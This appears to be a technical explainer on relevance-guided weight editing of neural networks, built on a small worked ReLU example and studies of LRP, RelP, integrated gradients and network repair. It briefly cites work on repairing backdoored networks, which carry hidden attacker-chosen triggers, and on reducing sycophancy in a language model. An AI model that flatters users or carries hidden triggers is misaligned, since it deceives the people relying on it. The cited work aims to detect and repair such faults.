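# Editing Network Weights to Raise or Lower a Chosen Neuron's Output, Guided by Relevance

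## The procedure and the small network used as an example

A neural network is a program that computes its answers using a large set of stored numbers called weights. Training normally sets the weights, but a person can also change them by hand afterwards. One procedure starts from a single input, such as a photograph or a sentence. The editor works out which parts of that input mattered to the network's answer and picks a neuron, a unit inside the network, that those parts feed into. The editor then changes the weights leading to that neuron in small steps until it responds more strongly or more weakly to the same input. The new weights also affect every later input, including ones nobody looked at during the edit, which causes most of the procedure's difficulties.

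### Neurons, weights and gradients

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, and the function's output is its activation. A larger incoming number raises the sum if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021), a work on repairing image classifiers, writes the sum as N(X) = Σ wᵢ·Nᵢ(X) + b, where X is the input, the Nᵢ are the neurons in the previous layer, the wᵢ are the weights and b is the bias.

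In a simple network, neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its numbers from the one before it. A neuron in the second layer therefore connects directly to neurons in the first layer, with a single weight for each connection, but connects to the input only through those neurons.

The word "neuron" means somewhat different things in different networks. In image classifiers, the unit that people edit is often a convolutional filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, so one filter has many activations at once. For language models, *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a neuron as one row of a first weight matrix, which holds the neuron's incoming weights, together with one column of a second, which holds its outgoing weights.

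Training sets the weights using gradients. A program runs the network on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are with a loss function, and calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight alone grew slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. A gradient step moves every weight a little, in proportion to its rate, in the direction that lowers the loss. The editing procedure depends on the fact that gradients can be calculated in the same way for any number the network computes, including the activation of a single neuron.

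### The example network

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs (x1, x2 and x3), two layers of two neurons each, and no biases.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 + x3)
- g = ReLU(h1 + 0.5·h2), which gives output 1
- k = ReLU(2·h1 − h2), which gives output 2

The weights are the multipliers in these formulas. For example, the weight from x2 to h1 is −1, and the weight from h2 to g is 0.5. The editor computes the change on A = (3, 1, 1), called the edit input. On A, h1 is 3 − 1 = 2 and h2 is 1 + 1 = 2, so g is 2 + 0.5·2 = 3 and k is 2·2 − 2 = 2. Two other inputs, B and C, are for comparison.

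| Input | h1 | h2 | g (output 1) | k (output 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B = (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C = (4, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

On B, the sum for h1 is −1 and the sum for k is −4, so ReLU sets both to zero. B therefore reaches g only through h2, while C reaches it only through h1, so it is easy to see which path an edit acted along.

The task is to raise g on A from 3 to 4, so g is the target neuron. Its upstream weights are all the weights on paths from the input to g. Six of these are nonzero, two on g's incoming connections and four in the first layer. The four first-layer weights also lie on paths to k, so changing them can also change output 2.

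More than one edit can raise g on A to 4. Raising the h1-to-g weight from 1 to 1.5 gives 3 + 1 = 4, and raising the h2-to-g weight from 0.5 to 1 instead gives 2 + 2 = 4. The two edits have different effects on the comparison inputs. Raising the weight from h1 leaves g at 2 on B and increases it to 6 on C, while raising the weight from h2 increases g to 4 on B and leaves it at 4 on C.

### The four steps

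1. Compute relevance on one input. Relevance is a number for each input or neuron that states how much it contributed to a chosen output, and one way to get it is to pass the output score backwards through the network, dividing it up at each layer. The part of the input with high relevance, such as a patch of an image or a few words, is the relevance region.
2. Choose a neuron that the relevance region feeds, directly or through other neurons. In the example x1 feeds g through h1.
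3. Change the upstream weights by gradient steps, each of which moves the neuron's activation on the edit input a little towards the wanted value.
4. Check what else changed. In the example this means recomputing g on B and C, and k on all three inputs.

### Reasons for making such an edit

One reason to change a neuron's output is to correct a network that relies on a wrong cue. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, trained a classifier to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, using photographs in which some of the benign lesions had coloured patches on the skin beside them. The classifier reached 87.5% accuracy on images with patches and 61.5% on images without, so it had partly learned to rely on the patches. The obvious remedy is to retrain it, which requires finding or making better data. *NeuronTune*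 (2025) points out that labels for which examples contain the misleading cue are hard to get and often need costly human work. It proposes instead to find the neurons that the cue affects and reduce their influence on the prediction.

Often nobody knows in advance what the wrong cue is. Levin, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, examined a photograph of a great white shark that a classifier labelled "killer whale" with 78% confidence. They found the filters most responsible for the error and traced the pixels that drove them to a seal and a boat elsewhere in the picture. Covering the seal alone did not correct the label, but covering both did. Someone editing a network needs this kind of link between an image region and a few units before deciding which neuron to turn down.

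A second reason is to find out what a neuron does. A neuron may be active whenever a network behaves in a certain way without helping to cause that behaviour, so changing its activation and watching the behaviour is a more direct test than observing when it is active. Su and colleagues did this in language models. They amplified neurons that had been more active under descriptions of one value orientation, such as conservation, suppressed those more active under its opposite, and scored the text that the models then wrote. They changed activations as the models ran, but one could run the same test by editing the upstream weights.

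### Differences from steering, fine-tuning and deletion

Steering changes activations at run time and leaves the weights unchanged. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026), on investment bias in language models, steers by adding a fixed amount to a single neuron's activation at every token, without changing the prompt. In the example network, adding 1 to g on every run changes its values on A, B and C from 3, 2 and 4 to 4, 3 and 5. The addition is the same for every input, and the network behaves as before once it stops. The effect of a weight change, however, is proportional to the number arriving on that connection, which is why raising the weight from h1 had no effect on B and twice as much effect on C as on A. *SALVE* (2025), which rescales weights in a network's final layer, draws the same distinction, noting that the effect of its edit depends on each sample's activation pattern.

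Changing a neuron's output can be equivalent to changing its weights. Su and colleagues multiply some activations by a factor where others add a constant, and for a ReLU neuron without a bias, multiplying the activation by a positive factor gives exactly the same result as multiplying all its incoming weights by that factor. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) uses the gradient to find the neuron most responsible for a violation, then tunes that neuron's output rather than its weights for efficiency. Changing activations can cause side effects even when the weights are left alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict, before anyone steers a language model towards one behaviour, which other behaviours will shift and in which direction.

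Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights, using gradient steps, but it trains for particular network outputs. This difference is easy to miss in the example when the target is g, which is itself an output, but it is clear when the target is h1. Suppose someone fine-tunes the network to make output 1 equal 4 on A. Raising the weight from h2 to g is enough to do this and leaves h1 at 2, so getting the desired output doesn't guarantee that a particular hidden neuron changes. A classification loss would also usually lower output 2, because it compares the outputs with one another.

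Some other methods also restrict which weights can change, but they don't aim for a particular change in a chosen neuron's output. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) tries to make a language model less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter its users. It fine-tunes a few selected neurons on example answers, setting the gradient to zero for all the others, but does not specify what the selected neurons' activations should be. Levin and colleagues took one gradient step to lower the classification loss on a single misclassified image, allowing at most 1% of the filters to change. Updating about 150 filters corrected as large a share of such images as updating the whole network.

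Yang and colleagues offer one comparison between aiming at activations and aiming at outputs. Their method adjusts a layer so that an image with the misleading cue produces the same activations as a cleaned copy of the image. On the skin lesions, using ten cleaned images, it cut the accuracy gap between images with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5, while accuracy on images without patches went from 61.5% to 61%. Fine-tuning on twenty cleaned images left a gap of 11.5 points and lowered accuracy on images without patches to 53%. The two methods differ in more than their target, so the result cannot be credited to the activation target alone.

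Deletion, or pruning, permanently fixes a neuron's activation at zero. It is imprecise and can work in only one direction. In the example, no deletion can raise g on A. Removing h1 lowers g to 1, and removing h2 lowers it to 2. Removing h2 also raises k on A from 2 to 4, because h2 had been lowering k. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports similar problems in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off 23 neurons tied to Van Gogh's style damaged pictures of unrelated subjects, and switching off 14 neurons tied to dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs. When Levin and colleagues pruned the filters most responsible for each error, they corrected at most 12% of the misclassified images. They reached that figure by pruning around 30 filters, and pruning more made the results worse.

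However, deleting neurons is sometimes only slightly less effective than fine-tuning them. *BDefects4NN* (2024) tested repairs on networks with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. Pruning the suspect neurons scored 39.54% on average at weakening the attack, compared with 41.45% for fine-tuning them.

### Where the parts come from

The procedure has no settled name, and no known study tests its four steps together. The steps come from separate lines of work, so an experiment from any one line is evidence about only part of the procedure.

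Relevance comes from research on explaining networks. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defined the "conductance" of a hidden neuron, which ties the neuron's importance to particular inputs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fully describes relevance and the choice of neurons for networks trained by reinforcement learning. Its method passes relevance from the output back to a late layer, keeps the smallest set of neurons that covers a given percentage of the total relevance, and then runs a second pass from each of those neurons to the input to see which region feeds it. The method does not edit the network. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers using XAI methods* that researchers who use explanations to improve a network mostly do so while training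 one from scratch.

Work on changing weights belongs largely to the field of neural network repair, where finding the faulty neurons and altering them are usually separate stages. *Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scores each neuron's contribution to a fault and then optimises the neurons with the worst scores. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also picks neurons by their contribution to the faulty output, but it avoids gradients when changing the weights. It instead uses an evolutionary search, which tries many variants and repeatedly adapts towards the better ones. Yang and colleagues use a relevance method to choose a whole layer and then make a rank-one edit, a change to the layer's weight matrix built from one input direction and one output direction.

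The method most similar in form is a repair that Usman and colleagues demonstrate on a network much like the example above, with two inputs, two layers of two ReLU neurons and zero biases. The network misclassified the input (1.5, 2). One second-layer neuron was on for this input but off for all the inputs that the network classified correctly. Usman and colleagues changed a single weight leading into that neuron from −1.5 to −1.9, which switched it off and corrected the class. The four inputs that the network had already classified correctly kept their classes and their patterns of active neurons. The repair targets a neuron's activation on a given input and includes a check on other inputs. However, Usman and colleagues chose the neuron by comparing on-off patterns between inputs, without a relevance region, and found the new weight with a constraint solver instead of gradient steps.

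## Computing which inputs and neurons mattered

The procedure starts by calculating relevance, which can be done with several methods. The most common methods agree exactly on the example network but often disagree on larger ones, so it matters which method the editor uses and whether anyone has checked it against the network's behaviour.

### Gradient times input

The simplest relevance score multiplies each input's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input:

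Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the chosen output, and the gradient measures how fast it changes as an input changes, not as a weight changes.

Every neuron in the example is on for input A, so output 1 reduces to g = (x1 − x2) + 0.5·(x2 + x3) = x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3. The gradients are 1, −0.5 and 0.5, and multiplying them by A = (3, 1, 1) gives relevances of 3, −0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 3, the value of g. The relevance of x2 is negative because x2 lowers g through h1 by more than it raises g through h2. The same formula gives relevances of 2·1 = 2 for hidden neuron h1 and 2·0.5 = 1 for h2.

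However, a gradient only describes small changes. Setting x1 to zero on A lowers g from 3 to 1, a drop of 2 rather than 3. This is because h1 turns off once x1 falls to 1, and lowering x1 further has no effect.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with this problem by averaging the gradient over a whole path. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and the method follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

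IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over perhaps ten or twenty points, and each point needs its own gradient calculation.

With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the gradient in the example is the same all the way to A, so the scores are again 3, −0.5 and 0.5. With B = (0, 1, 3) as the baseline, they are 2, 0 and −1. For the first third of the way from B to A, h1 is off and x1 has no effect, so the average gradient for x1 is 2/3. The score of x2 is zero because A and B have the same x2. The scores add up to 1, the difference between g on A and g on B. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains why g is 3 rather than 0, and the second explains why g is higher on A than on B. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that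 all of them depend on some choice of this kind, and ask researchers to report it along with the map.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that works backwards one layer at a time. The output starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each neuron j then divides its relevance among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its sum:

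Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In this basic rule, zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight from i to j, and zⱼ is the pre-activation of j. If a unit feeds several neurons, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The calculation for output 1 on A goes as follows.

1. The relevance of g is 3. Its sum consists of 2 from h1 and 1 from h2, so h1 receives 2 and h2 receives 1.
2. The sum of h1 consists of 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. Its relevance of 2 therefore splits into 3/2·2 = 3 for x1 and −1/2·2 = −1 for x2.
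3. The sum of h2 consists of 1 from x2 and 1 from x3, so its relevance of 1 splits into 0.5 for each.
4. In total x1 has 3, x2 has −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and x3 has 0.5.

The relevances in every layer add up to 3. Bach and colleagues call this property conservation and define LRP by it, so many rules count as LRP. They also show that conservation alone does not make a map sensible. If each neuron split its relevance among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions, the inputs in the example would receive 1.5, 1 and 0.5. These also add up to 3, but x2 would appear to support g even though it lowers g.

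The basic rule gives the same numbers as gradient times input here because an active ReLU neuron with no bias outputs exactly the sum of its input contributions. If the neuron's relevance is its activation times a gradient, dividing by the sum cancels the activation and leaves the contribution zᵢⱼ times that gradient. Gradient times input gives the same result one layer down.

Gradient times input and LRP give different results with other activation functions. Suppose g used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off near 1, instead of ReLU. Its output on A would be tanh(3) = 0.995, and its slope there would be only about 0.01. Gradient times input would then give h1 and h2 relevances of 0.02 and 0.01, as if they hardly mattered. LRP would divide the whole output between them, giving 0.66 and 0.33. Integrated gradients would do the same if the path started with both hidden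 activations at zero.

### Biases, near-zero sums and other rules

Suppose g had a bias of 6, which would make its value on A 9. Bach and colleagues include the bias in zⱼ, so h1 receives 2/9 of the relevance and h2 receives 1/9, which is 2 and 1 as before. The other 6 is assigned to the bias, so the relevances of the inputs no longer add up to the output. In general, the units below receive a fraction 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ of the neuron's relevance, which is very small when zⱼ comes mostly from the bias.

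Bach and colleagues also allow the user to pass the remainder of 6 to the inputs. Dividing it equally would give h1 5 and h2 4. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, write the basic rule with only the weighted inputs in the denominator, which would give 6 and 3. Both methods restore the total of 9, but they credit inputs with activation that those inputs did not cause. Leaving the remainder with the bias is more useful for an editor because it shows that most of the neuron's activation does not come from the input. It also keeps the basic rule equal to gradient times input in a ReLU network.

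Leaving the bias out of the denominator can also produce very large relevances when the weighted inputs nearly cancel. Suppose h1 had a bias of 2 and an input with x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1. The weighted inputs, 1.01 and −1, would sum to 0.01, and the bias would raise the activation to 2.01. If the relevance were also 2.01, dividing by 0.01 would give x1 a relevance of 203.01 and x2 a relevance of −201. Nyiri and Gibaru found that such divisions spoil relevance maps in practice. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits on uneven grey backgrounds. It reached 91% accuracy on validation images, but the pixels that this rule ranked highest were a poor guide to the digit. Their paper promotes their own rule, which avoids the division.

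The usual remedy is to add a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the two inputs in the case just described receive 2.01 and −1.99. These add up to 0.02, so almost all the relevance is lost, and a larger ε removes more. Sarpong and Commey list this rule as equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases, which is true only if ε is negligible. On A, ε = 1 halves the relevance of every input.

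Another family of rules favours positive contributions. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues describe the γ rule in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. As γ grows, the influence of negative contributions shrinks toward zero. The table compares the rules on A.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
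|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, basic LRP, or integrated gradients from zero | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LRP with ε = 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| LRP with γ = 1 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from B | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The relevance of x2 changes sign between the rows, even though the network and the input are the same. Setting x2 to zero raises g from 3 to 3.5, so the negative sign is correct. People still use the γ rule because it produces cleaner maps. According to Nyiri and Gibaru, a common recipe for images applies the γ rule in the layers near the input and either γ or ε in the layers above.

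LRP can also depend on how the network is written. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers, which after training apply a fixed rescaling and shift. Pahde and colleagues point out that merging such a layer into its neighbour leaves every output unchanged but can change the relevances. They recommend merging these layers before applying LRP.

### Language models and RelP

Plain gradients and the basic LRP rule both handle some operations in language models poorly. Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), collects LRP rules for these operations into one method. The model runs forwards as usual, but the backward calculation treats certain quantities as constants, fixed at their values from the forward pass.

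- Normalisation layers divide activations by a factor that grows with their overall size. Doubling all the activations leaves the result the same, so under gradient times input the relevances entering the layer add up to roughly zero, whatever the output was. RelP freezes the factor, which turns the layer into multiplication by a constant.
- Many models use the function SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) instead of ReLU, where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1. RelP freezes σ(z), which replaces the slope of the function with the ratio of its output to its input. At z = −2 the slope is −0.09 and the ratio is 0.12, so the two differ even in sign. For ReLU they are equal, which is why the example network cannot show the difference.
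- Attention layers combine information from different tokens (words or pieces of words), using mixing weights that the model computes from the text. RelP freezes these mixing weights. A word that mattered only by directing attention to another word therefore gets no relevance for doing so.
- Where the model multiplies two activations, gradient times input credits the full product to each of them and so counts it twice. RelP halves the gradient, giving each factor half the product.

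For a single input, a neuron's relevance is its activation times the modified gradient. For two inputs being compared, such as a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, it is the difference between the neuron's activations times the modified gradient. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs ten or more.

A neuron can affect the output directly or through later neurons, and a relevance score can count either the direct effect or the total. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which traces how a language model learns a grammatical rule, explains that counting only direct effects underrates neurons that work through later ones, while counting total effects can credit an early neuron and a later one for the same contribution. This overlap also occurs in the example, where h1's relevance of 2 is part of the same 3 that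 the inputs receive one layer down.

Someone has to choose the LRP rules for each type of model, although software can now do much of this work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines LRP for individual mathematical operations instead of whole layers. Its program could process 31,464 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio. This shows that LRP will run on most architectures, but not whether its maps are right.

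### From a map to a region

To get a relevance region from a map, the editor must choose which pixels or words to keep. One option is to keep a fixed share of the pixels. Nyiri and Gibaru show the most relevant 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, arguing that the appearance of a coloured heatmap depends too much on its display settings. Another option is to keep everything whose relevance exceeds a set fraction of the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do this for neurons, with a cut-off of 0.5% of the summed scores of the model's five most likely next tokens. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons were above the cut-off.

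Which inputs are kept depends on both the rule and the threshold. With a threshold of 10% of g, or 0.3 in the example, the basic rule keeps x1 and x3, while the rule that counts only positive contributions keeps all three inputs. Ranking by absolute value would tie x2 with x3 under the basic rule. A third kind of threshold keeps the smallest set that covers a given percentage of the total, as the reinforcement-learning method in *Attention Trajectories* does with neurons. Negative relevance can make this misleading. In the example, x1 alone covers 100% of the total because x2 and x3 cancel out, yet removing either of them changes g.

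Raw gradient maps are often speckled because a small change in the input can switch neurons on or off. In the example, the gradient of g with respect to x1 is 1 when x1 is slightly larger than x2, and 0 when it is slightly smaller. SmoothGrad, a method that Pahde and colleagues describe, averages the gradient maps from many noisy copies of the input, which would give a gradient of about 0.5 near that boundary. The average is more stable, but it describes the network around the input rather than at it. Since the edit changes the neuron's activation on one exact input, too much smoothing can hide which connections are active there.

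Some methods produce coarse regions from the start. Grad-CAM, a common method for image classifiers, weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients and overlays the result on the image. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used it on a network whose late layer has a 14 by 14 grid. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map could locate the hand but not the edges of individual fingers.

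The region also depends on where the backward calculation starts. Starting from output 1 gives x3 a relevance of 0.5. Starting from h1 gives x1 a relevance of 3 and x2 a relevance of −1, while x3 gets 0 because it does not feed h1. An editor who plans to change h1 therefore needs the maps for both h1 and the output. In language models, the region behind a neuron can be spread over a long stretch of text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and traced their strongest activations back to the text. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

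### Whether the maps reflect the network

Since the methods give different maps, they cannot all be equally good guides to the same question. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.)

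In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published a basic test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and computed the maps again. Some popular methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps mostly traced edges in the image. Researchers still use the test. In the sign-language study, randomising the final part of the network turned the Grad-CAM maps into a nearly uniform field, as it should. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and it can still mark the wrong region.

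A deletion test removes the most relevant pixels or words first and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the most relevant parts first. The sign-language study ran both tests on 200 images to compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps fit tightly around the fingers. The tighter maps looked better but were less faithful. When the network was given only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, because it had been using the whole hand and some of the surroundings.

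LRP has done fairly well in these tests. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compared several methods on the image classifier ResNet-18, using maps smoothed with noise and reduced to their top pixels. Confidence fell most steeply when the deleted pixels were chosen by LRP or by RISE, which hides random parts of the image and measures how the output changes. It fell least with Grad-CAM's pixels. However, when the maps came from the network's final layer, a single deletion step changed the predicted class for most methods, including some that located objects poorly. The paper suggests that deleting pixels in a grid-like pattern disrupts the image by itself, so a fall in confidence does not always mean that the deleted pixels were relevant.

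Scores also depend on the exact version of the test. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested eight methods on a model that answers questions about images, using the MMStar question set. On the questions that the model answered correctly, AttnLRP, an LRP variant for transformers, came second in one version of the insertion test, with 0.560 against 0.603 for VTRACE. The lowest score was 0.493. In another version, AttnLRP came fifth, with 0.389 against 0.466 for VTRACE.

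Some researchers use a deletion test to choose the LRP rules. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used one to pick the most faithful combination of rules for each of three models of gene activity. Choosing and testing the rules on the same data would make them look better than they are, so the study ranked the genes using one set of cells and measured the effect of hiding them in other cells.

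The standard comparison for hidden units is activation patching. The tester replaces a unit's activation on one prompt with its activation on another, reruns the model and measures how the output changes. Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which a model had to work out which of two people received an object, with the two names swapped within each pair. In eight models, they tested how closely RelP and the equivalent method using ordinary gradients matched patching. For the outputs of the MLP blocks, the parts of a language model that contain its neurons, the correlation with patching in GPT-2 Large was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. These scores were sums over all the numbers in a block's output, so the experiment did not test the relevance of single neurons.

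Arora and colleagues ranked single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by their relevance to matching a verb to a singular or plural subject. They computed relevance on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others by keeping the top neurons and setting the rest to their average activations. With about 200 neurons chosen by RelP, the model preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as the full model did. Setting only those 200 to their averages nearly removed the preference. Matching this result with integrated gradients took more neurons. Jafari and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of similar behaviour in the much smaller Pythia-70M. Part of the gap may come from what counts as a neuron, since Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller by using activations inside the MLP block instead of its outputs.

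Two methods can also agree closely on a narrow task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* found that RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in the model pythia-1b. All 18 neurons in the final circuit, chosen after causal tests, were in the top 35 of both lists. RelP supplied the candidates for those tests, so the circuit could be missing important neurons that RelP ranked low.

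Attribution scores agree less with causal tests on longer and less uniform text. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on module that changes a language model's activations at each token to make the model behave as if its prompt had contained, or lacked, a certain suggestion. They scored each change with integrated gradients, then measured the real effects of the five highest-scoring changes and five random ones in each text by removing them one at a time. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Ranking the changes by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so a good part of the agreement, especially in the DeepSeek model, came from larger changes having larger effects.

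## Choosing the neuron, and whether relevance finds the right weights

After finding a relevance region, the editor chooses a neuron and the weights that lead to it. In the example network on input A, the region is x1, which has a relevance of 3 for output 1. It is easy to list the neurons that x1 feeds, but harder to decide which weights to change, because a connection can have low relevance and still be a good place to edit.

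### From a region to candidate neurons

For a direct connection, the editor can calculate the contribution as LRP does, by multiplying the input's value by the weight. On A, x1 contributes 3 to h1 and 0 to h2, because x1 is not connected to h2.

For an indirect connection, the editor multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products for paths where every neuron is active.

- x1 reaches g through h1 only, so its path sum is 1·1 = 1.
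- x2 reaches g through h1 and h2, so its path sum is (−1)·1 + 1·0.5 = −0.5.
- x3 reaches g through h2 only, so its path sum is 1·0.5 = 0.5.

These sums are the gradients behind the relevances calculated earlier. They depend on the input. On B, for example, h1 is off and the path sum from x1 to g is zero. A network with ten layers of a thousand neurons has 10³⁰ paths from each input to each output, but the backward gradient calculation computes their sum without listing them. Opposite effects can cancel in the sum, so someone who wants to weaken only one of x2's two opposite effects on g has to look at the paths separately.

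To find candidates, the editor can first score how strongly the region drives each neuron by multiplying the input value by the path sum. For x1, the scores are 3 for h1, 0 for h2 and 6 for k. Because k scores highest but has no effect on output 1, the editor also multiplies each score by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron, which leaves 3 for h1 and 0 for both h2 and k. The score of h1 is higher than its overall relevance of 2 because the overall relevance also includes a contribution of −1 from x2, which is outside the region.

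Researchers who study language models often rank every neuron, rather than only those in a chosen region, by its activation times the gradient of the output. Arora and colleagues did this with single prompts and matched pairs, and again found that a small set of neurons could account for the behaviour. They also calculated scores between neurons to show which ones feed into others. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found small groups of neurons that linked the city to its state, and steering these groups changed the model's answer.

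Their method treats the same neuron at two different tokens as two separate units. But a neuron uses the same incoming weights at every token, so editing the weights of a neuron picked for its effect at one token also changes its output at all the others.

### Relevance as the effect of removing a unit

This kind of score dates from the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for units they could remove from a network without harming it. They first considered judging a unit by the size of its outgoing weights, but saw several ways this could go wrong. Large weights can cancel each other's effects, and the units receiving them may already be near their maximum or have little influence themselves. The unit's own activation may also hardly vary, in which case a constant could replace it.

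They instead defined the relevance of unit i as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it:

ρᵢ = E(without i) − E(with i)

Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit. To avoid this, Mozer and Smolensky multiplied each unit's activation by a coefficient αᵢ, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the unit is removed. They then estimated the effect of removal from the slope at 1:

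ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ

Since αᵢ only scales the activation, this slope equals the activation times the gradient of the error with respect to the activation. The modern score has the same form but uses an output instead of the error. In the example, deleting either h1 or h2 on A lowers g by exactly that neuron's relevance, because g stays on in both cases.

Mozer and Smolensky tested the measure on a small network with four inputs, whose correlations with the correct answer were 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input, but it learned weights of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, which decreased with the correlations. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others barely changed it.

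The choice of error measure also affected the relevance estimates. In another network, one hidden unit handled a rule covering fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. Absolute errors gave average relevances of 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. Squared errors gave 0.029 and 0.033, reversing the order, because the slope of a squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. Computing relevance from a loss that is already close to zero can cause the same problem, which is a reason to start from an output score instead.

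Ranking by weight size is still common in pruning. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether larger weights matter more in image classifiers. By "neuron" they mean a single weight, so their results are about connections, not whole units. They set weights to zero one at a time, ranked them by how much accuracy fell, and compared this ranking with a ranking by size. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25%, compared with about 10% expected for unrelated rankings. The comparison is noisy in large networks because removing one weight barely changes accuracy.

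Large weights did matter more as a group. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the top tenth lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. The ranking covered the whole network, so part of this difference may come from the layers where large weights are common. Chen and colleagues also removed groups of weights and retrained the rest. In the two larger networks, the damage that retraining could not repair came mainly from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Weight size therefore gives an editor some information, but too little to choose individual connections.

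### Why relevance and editability differ

Relevance measures what the present weights pass on. The effect of changing a weight depends on the activation arriving at it and on how strongly the receiving neuron affects the output. Let a be the arriving activation, w the weight, and δ the gradient of the output with respect to the receiving neuron's sum. Then

relevance passed along the connection = w·a·δ

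change in output per unit change in the weight = a·δ

The relevance is the second quantity multiplied by the current weight. The table gives both for every upstream weight of g on input A, including the two that are zero.

| Connection | Weight | Relevance passed | Change in g per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to g | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 to g | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 to h1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| x2 to h1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
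| x3 to h1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 to h2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
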